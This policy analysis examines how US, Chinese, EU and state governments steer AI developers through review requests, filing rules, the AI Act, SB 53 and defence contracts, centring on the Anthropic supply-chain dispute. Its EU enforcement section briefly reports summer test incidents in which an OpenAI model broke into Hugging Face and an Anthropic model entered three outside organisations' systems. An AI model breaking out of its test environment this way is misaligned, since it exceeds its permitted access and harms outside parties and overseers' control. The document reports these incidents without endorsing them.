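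A request is voluntary to the extent that a company can refuse it without the government penalizing it. The 2024 testing agreements were fairly voluntary by this standard, since no developer is known to have faced a penalty for staying out. The request about GPT-5.6 was much less so, because when Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June, Lutnick's department had kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for 12 days, with no end date. According to Sacks, that order came after Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. Altman would have had reason to fear similar treatment if he refused, even if Lutnick mentioned none of this.

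American courts draw a similar line in free speech cases. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator was accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA. The Supreme Court held that officials may persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing someone's speech. Judges consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

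It is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech, but the same questions help in assessing the GPT-5.6 request. The two accounts of Lutnick's tone conflict, and neither mentions a penalty. His department claimed power over hosted models and had just used it. OpenAI did not call the request a threat, but it called the limited launch the "strongest path to broader availability", which implies it expected that refusing would make a broad release slower or less certain. On balance, the request looks like pressure, though milder than an order.

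Pressure alone does not prove that the government changed OpenAI's plans. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. A company that cannot refuse a request may be willing to grant it anyway, in which case the pressure has not changed its decision. A developer that could safely refuse might still postpone a launch because officials showed it evidence of a danger it had missed.

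The Commerce Department has a practical reason to threaten an order rather than issue one. Its authority over hosted models is doubtful, and if a company sued over an order, a judge might reject that authority, which would weaken every later request that relies on it. A phone call gives the company much less to sue over, so the legal question stays unresolved and the threat remains credible.

A company could test how voluntary the process is more easily than a court could, by declining a review, launching a covered model on its own date and seeing whether an order followed. None has had much reason to try, because a new product would be at stake and Anthropic's 19 days are the precedent.

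## Do binding rules in China, Europe and US states steer developers more?

China, the European Union and several US states have passed AI laws that set out in advance what companies must do and what penalties they could face for disobeying. The voluntary US review of new models does not do this. Only China requires developers to get official clearance before the public can use a product.

### China's filing system

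Since August 2023, companies have had to file a generative AI service with the authorities before opening it to the public in mainland China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and files the service itself through the CAC's provincial office. An app built on a model that has already been filed needs only local registration.

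A company must wait for the authorities to accept its filing before it launches. The filing includes a security assessment, for which a government standards committee published detailed tests in 2024. The company checks its model against 31 kinds of risk, the first of which is incitement to overthrow the socialist system. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should refuse, and no more than 5% on a list of those it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything that touches on politics.

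The number of filed services grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, plus 955 registered apps, as reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October, or about 66 a month, compared with 37 a month in 2025. The system is clearly not stopping the flow of new products. But the CAC does not publish how many applications it turned down or how long the successful ones took, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up.

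Filing affects content most. For example, DeepSeek's own app does not answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Chinese internet companies censored such subjects long before 2023, but the filing rules turned a general duty to do so into a test with a pass mark.

The rules delay releases, but unevenly. Baidu announced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once the first approvals came through. Apple waited much longer. According to a November 2026 headline on the site of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed its filing for tablets and laptops, two years after its American launch. Apple also had to find a Chinese partner to supply AI for its devices there, so the filing accounts for only part of the wait. Chinese developers seem to update their services with little delay.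 The CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October, although some of the 133 new filings may be new versions of old products.

Little evidence suggests that filing limits models' capabilities. The tests do not measure whether a model can break into computers or help design a pathogen. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing.

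Judged by the three tests, the filing system does well on compliance and on its main aim, controlling what chatbots tell the Chinese public. Companies have changed their products' answers, and sometimes their launch dates, to pass. The system has affected how powerful AI becomes much less than American chip controls have.

### Small state stakes and limits on foreign owners

The Chinese state also owns small stakes in some of the companies it regulates. In 2021 a firm owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. The firm also received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

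The stakes let the state see decisions before the company announces them. However, there is no well-documented case of a state-appointed director changing when a company released a model or how it trained one. The CAC can already stop a public launch by refusing the filing, so it has little need for a board vote. Ordinary public investment may matter more to younger developers. Z.ai, for instance, has raised money from funds owned by several Chinese cities, which presumably gives it a reason to keep local officials happy.

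China also limits foreign ownership. It caps foreign stakes in many internet businesses at 50%. Since 2021, its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has led security reviews of foreign takeovers in important areas of technology. The best-known case concerns Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as market research.

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark, then closed those offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) notes that the move got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI. Meta bought the company in late December for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials began investigating almost at once, and in the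 spring of 2026 ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", but it obeyed the order to unwind it. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the business back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete what they had created since the day of the sale (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

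The Manus order passes the tests of compliance and change as clearly as any in this field, since Meta had already completed the purchase. It also reached well beyond China, to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but Chinese advertisers paid it about $18 billion in 2024, which gave it a strong reason not to defy Beijing.

It is less certain that the order achieved China's aim. China Money Network sees the order as part of an effort to keep American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. But Meta had already owned Manus for months, and its engineers kept whatever they had learned. Manus also remained a Singaporean company. The order probably does more to deter other Chinese founders from moving abroad and selling to an American buyer, since they now know that Beijing may cancel the sale. Like Beijing's discouragement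 of H200 purchases, the order put national self-reliance ahead of what the companies wanted.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act doesn't require permission to launch a general-purpose model. It requires every developer that offers one in the EU to document it, summarise its training data publicly and have a policy for respecting copyright. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must:

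- notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that the model meets the threshold
- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce the risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion if sales continued at their July to September 2026 pace.

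The AI Office does not intend to start with fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice", and says that in one important way nothing would change in August. The office is also small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

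The EU has meanwhile postponed other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

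The postponement can be used to test Lindblom's argument, because the government announced a measure and then held it back. Large European companies had petitioned for a delay. But the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, so fear of losing investment is not the only possible explanation. The duties on the most capable models, which fall mostly on American companies, stayed in place.

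### Who signed the code of practice

A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the original list.

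Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still comply with the Act and find its own way to show that it does. No public penalty has followed.

The signatures are weak evidence of steering. The safety chapter requires a framework much like the ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published before the code existed, so by signing, these companies mostly repeated public commitments. Their commitments to the EU are harder to withdraw, though. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause by publishing a new policy, but the Act would still require it to reduce systemic risks.

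### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, saw the requests as the end of a very cooperative period.

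The next requests concerned the summer's accidents, in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office wrote to both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission's questions included how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

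In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet fined a developer under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model.

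An investigation would face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and both models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the accidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the exemption covers the accidents, the Act may not apply to models before their release, when the worst known accidents have happened.

For now, developers appear to be complying with the Act's formal duties. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. But no developer is known to have changed a frontier model or moved its launch because of the duties on systemic risk. Those duties also did not prevent the accidents, which happened about a year after the duties began to apply but before the Commission could punish violations.

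### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in Europe, but the clearest cases resulted from older privacy and competition laws and had little or nothing to do with the AI Act.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to their data being used for training. Google delayed launching its chatbot Bard in the EU until July that year. In June, Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it the data protection assessment it needed. In both cases, a regulator's public statements confirm why the chatbot was unavailable.

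The evidence that regulation drove Meta's decision about its Llama models is weaker. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU the versions that handle images as well as text, and blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Meta was in a dispute with European regulators at the time over training on users' posts, so the explanation is believable. But no regulator had forbidden the models, and withholding them also put pressure on the EU to loosen its rules.

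In 2024 Apple held Apple Intelligence back from European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors equal access to some functions. A comparison with the Mac supports Apple's explanation, because the DMA does not cover the Mac's operating system and Mac users in Europe could use the same features that autumn. But Apple brought the features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025 with the DMA still in force, so the law delayed the launch or made it more expensive but did not prevent it.

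The dispute resumed in June 2026, when Apple said its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no date for a later launch. Apple said the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would force it to give other companies' assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. It had proposed a solution that it would introduce over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the DMA prohibits new products and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

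The two accounts are compatible. The DMA allows Apple to offer Siri AI in Europe, but not on terms that shut out competing assistants, and Apple preferred to wait. The law therefore changed Apple's behaviour, but not in the way the EU wanted, which was to give iPhone users more assistants to choose from.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. European law may not cover such internal use.

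No official has to approve the model. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

SB 53 is a weaker version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the legislature dropped annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to 30% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, among other provisions. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying also weakened SB 53.

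New York's RAISE Act was also greatly weakened before it became law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Its law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law.

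The large developers have published the frameworks California requires, but it is harder to establish whether they follow them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California has announced no penalty.

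The main argument for these laws is that they make voluntary promises enforceable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company writes the promises itself, and has some reason to promise less if it expects penalties for breaking them. It may also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so it could drop its pledge to pause without changing the document the law enforces.

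SB 53 has produced documents that would otherwise be less complete or not exist, and some go to officials who previously had no right to see them. This advances the aim of informing the public, but nobody has shown that the law has delayed or changed a model.

### Washington's attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but the order did not suspend SB 53.

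Later proposals paired limits on state laws with new federal rules. In June 2026 the House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A Senate draft in September went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

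Neither draft had become law by early December. On paper, both would put stronger duties on developers than the state laws they would replace. The Senate draft's power to block a model would go beyond anything in SB 53 and would give Washington the clear authority it lacked when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. The exchange might benefit a state that cares most about frontier safety, but states would lose the ability to respond quickly to new harms.

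### Do strict rules spread worldwide?

Supporters of European regulation often argue that companies will follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. Her theory applies only when making a separate version for each market is impractical or too expensive, a condition people tend to forget.

Frontier models meet the condition in one respect. Training is so expensive that developers normally sell the same underlying model everywhere, so the results of a safety test done for the Commission also apply to the model they sell in Brazil. Anyone in any country can read a report published to comply with California law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. But the leading companies already had them, so the laws may have spread a practice that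 began with the companies.

Features, data and access are much easier to divide by country. Apple sells iPhones with Siri AI in New York but without it in Paris. Meta did not license the image-handling versions of Llama 3.2 to people and companies based in the EU, although the weights were on public websites. Siri AI was also delayed in China, according to *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026), so Apple's product differs across at least three markets.

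In January 2026, after users of X had made sexualised images of real people with xAI's chatbot Grok, X announced both a worldwide restriction and a country-specific one. It said it would stop the Grok account on its platform from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for users everywhere. It blocked the generation of some other images only in countries where they were illegal. The Commission opened an investigation that month under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, but regulators and politicians in many countries had also protested, so the worldwide change cannot be attributed to the EU alone.

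As Bradford's theory would predict, China's rules have also spread through the political caution built into Chinese open-weight models. Other developers can sometimes remove that caution. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions the original avoided.

When companies can switch something on or off by country, they have tended to follow a rule only where it applies. A rule about how developers train their models should spread to other countries more readily, because training a second model costs far more than keeping separate settings. The Commission could test this by ordering a developer to reduce a danger in the model itself. The company would then have to retrain it for everyone, build a separate European version or leave the European market.

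## How much influence do government contracts buy?

Governments also buy AI, and they can attach conditions to their purchases without passing a law. In 2025 and 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop its remaining limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors.

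### What a buyer can demand

A government can start by deciding who may sell to it. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it the Top Secret clearance needed for classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude had to pass separate security reviews before officials could use it with sensitive unclassified data.

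The contract then settles what the buyer may do with the product. Anthropic let national security customers use Claude for some purposes that it restricted for other customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude or switch off a model it had delivered.

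The harshest step a government can take as a buyer is to bar a company from its contracts. The US government normally has to give the company notice and a chance to respond first. It can skip those steps if it designates the company a supply-chain risk, which means finding that the supplier endangers national security. Congress created this power mainly to guard against foreign sabotage.

### Two limits and a deadline

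In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. In the autumn the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

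Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI. For example, an agency can lawfully buy scattered records of people's movements and purchases, and AI makes it practical to combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

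Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since designating Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that the department needs it.

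Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

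He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

The department designated Anthropic under two laws at once. The older one, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, from 2018, covers similar acts by "any person". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. They have reached opposite conclusions:

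| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law until it could decide the case |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
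| 25 September | Appeals court | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's lawyers replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, during which the department gave the company high security clearances. The department raised no concern about supply-chain risk until after the dispute became public.

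The department's account of the danger also changed. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the department tests each new version before using it and had not explained why these tests would miss such tampering.

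The Washington court gave the department far more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military supply during a war. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in September the majority found that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 law and the Constitution. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

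The difference between "adversary" and "any person" only partly explains why the courts disagreed. They also disagreed about whether the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it. The district court's ruling still blocks the president's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

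On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not answered by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

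### Who should set the limits?

The policy case for the department does not depend on whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer might not know mid-operation whether a planned use was prohibited. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions if officials called them at the time, which would be a bad arrangement in a war.

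Anthropic's limits also raise a democratic objection. They applied even to uses Congress had allowed, so a private company was setting policy on surveillance and weapons without voters' approval. Anthropic could reply that any seller may decide what it sells, and that its engineers know best where Claude fails.

These arguments give the department a good reason to buy from someone else. Lin said it was free to do so, and Anthropic offered to help. They are a much weaker reason to stop other agencies from using Claude, or to forbid a defence contractor to use it in work unrelated to the military.

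### The directive of 5 June

While the cases were in court, the president gave national security agencies another way to drop a supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires them to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that a mission depends on. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors.

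An agency can end a contract for default if the supplier has broken it. It can also end one for convenience, which requires no fault, but it then usually has to pay for work already done. Ending a contract for convenience is much easier to defend in court than calling an American company a security threat.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the directive as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less clear, because it targets a company's ability to prevent use, and Lin found that Anthropic had no such ability once it had delivered Claude. The directive may therefore allow written limits that the supplier cannot enforce technically, though an agency that wanted to drop Anthropic would probably interpret it more broadly.

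The directive also lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include testing, "mission-critical applications" and sharing intelligence about threats. The White House evidently expected agencies to sometimes need a company they were supposed to drop.

### Purchasing rules for civilian agencies

Outside national security, the government first demanded much the same terms and then softened them. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many civilian agencies, published a draft AI clause. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the supplier's terms.

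Contractors would also have been responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though the firm had bought access on standard online terms it could not negotiate.

The June version scaled back the broad licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that this draft also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, and required the government to give a supplier written notice and time to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. GSA issued the final clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause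 took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested.

GSA's retreat on the licence supports Lindblom's argument only weakly. Officials may have feared losing the best suppliers, but they had also written a rule that small contractors could not obey.

### What the other developers signed

xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work when Hegseth set his deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the evening of 27 February, hours after the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. It kept its own safeguards running on the servers that host the model.

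Much of OpenAI's original wording tied these limits to existing law and department policy, so it was unclear how much they added. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Within days OpenAI renegotiated the contract to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans more explicitly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the first announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The department agreed to the new wording, which suggests that it objected less to limits than to a supplier deciding what they meant.

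Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allowed use for any lawful government purpose. In 2018 it had given up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Employees objected again in 2026, and some from Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google went ahead anyway. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

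The department got what it wanted from these companies, but there is little sign that its money changed their plans. xAI had never publicly asked for such limits. Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, before the $200 million agreements. OpenAI is the hardest to judge, because it wanted some of the same protections as Anthropic but accepted weaker versions. The department had several good suppliers to choose from, so it did not need to change any company's mind.

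### What $200 million is worth to a developer

The 2025 agreements were small relative to revenue for most of the developers that received them. The table compares the agreements' ceiling with each company's yearly revenue at about that time. For Anthropic and OpenAI, yearly revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Developer | Yearly revenue, mid-2025 | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
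| xAI | $0.5 billion (forecast) | 40% |
| Anthropic | $4 billion | 5% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 2% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion (2024) | 0.06% |

These shares overstate the contracts' value. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue had also grown to about $14 billion a year, so the most it could lose from the contract itself was:

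$0.1 billion ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7% of a year's revenue

Exclusion threatened far more. In court, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Taking $2 billion as the lowest reading of that phrase and adding a year of the contract gives:

($2 billion + $0.1 billion) ÷ $14 billion = 15% of a year's revenue

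The estimate comes from a company seeking a court's help, but the government offered no evidence to dispute it. Before the court intervened on 26 March, more than 100 companies had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic had more at stake in its supply of compute than in revenue. Amazon and Google, which supply much of the compute it uses to train and run Claude, both sell to the military. If they had obeyed Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" literally, Anthropic would have lost that compute. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a boycott.

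Anthropic still refused the last two concessions, even though the threat was about 20 times as large as the contract. Its rapid growth has since weakened the same threat. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, $2.1 billion would be about 3% of a year's revenue. A smaller developer with slower growth might well have given in.

### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. Lin's order cites news reports from that month that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so it was reportedly adopting Mythos while the rest of the department had orders to remove Anthropic's earlier products.

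Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage, and the government gave her no evidence to explain the contradiction. The reports also suggest that the government depended on its supplier. In April no other company was known to have a comparable model, and an agency responsible for protecting military networks could hardly ignore one so good at finding software flaws.

But an agency can want the best tool and still be able to work without it. The NSA also studies what dangerous models can do, so it had reason to examine Mythos whoever made it. Any dependence may have been brief, because OpenAI had a rival model by late June. Anthropic's bargaining power over the government, like its hold over foreign customers, probably depends on how far ahead its newest model is.

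### Could the Defense Production Act force a sale?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. It also lets the government collect information from industry, a power President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump later revoked that requirement.

The government would have its strongest case if it ordered a model that Anthropic already sells, on Anthropic's usual terms. It would have a harder time making Anthropic remove the two limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its limits are such terms. The government would answer that a company cannot use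 its own terms to escape a law meant for emergencies.

The most doubtful order would be one to retrain Claude to do things it now refuses to do, because the rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic would probably also argue that the government was forcing it to speak. But the limits on the department's use were set only by contract, so the government might not need any retraining, which makes Hegseth's threat more plausible. He did not carry out the threat, and no court has decided whether the Act allows such orders.

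Even a successful order would have secured little more than the current model. A frontier model falls behind within months, and the Act is poorly suited to making reluctant researchers do their best work on the next one. The department already feared hidden tampering and would have had more reason to fear it from a supplier that was forced to cooperate.

### Government uses and public releases

Bargaining over contracts influenced what the government could do with Claude. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security users and dropped most of its restrictions on those users before the talks failed. None of this is known to have changed what the public could buy or when. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on its own terms while the department was fighting the company in court.

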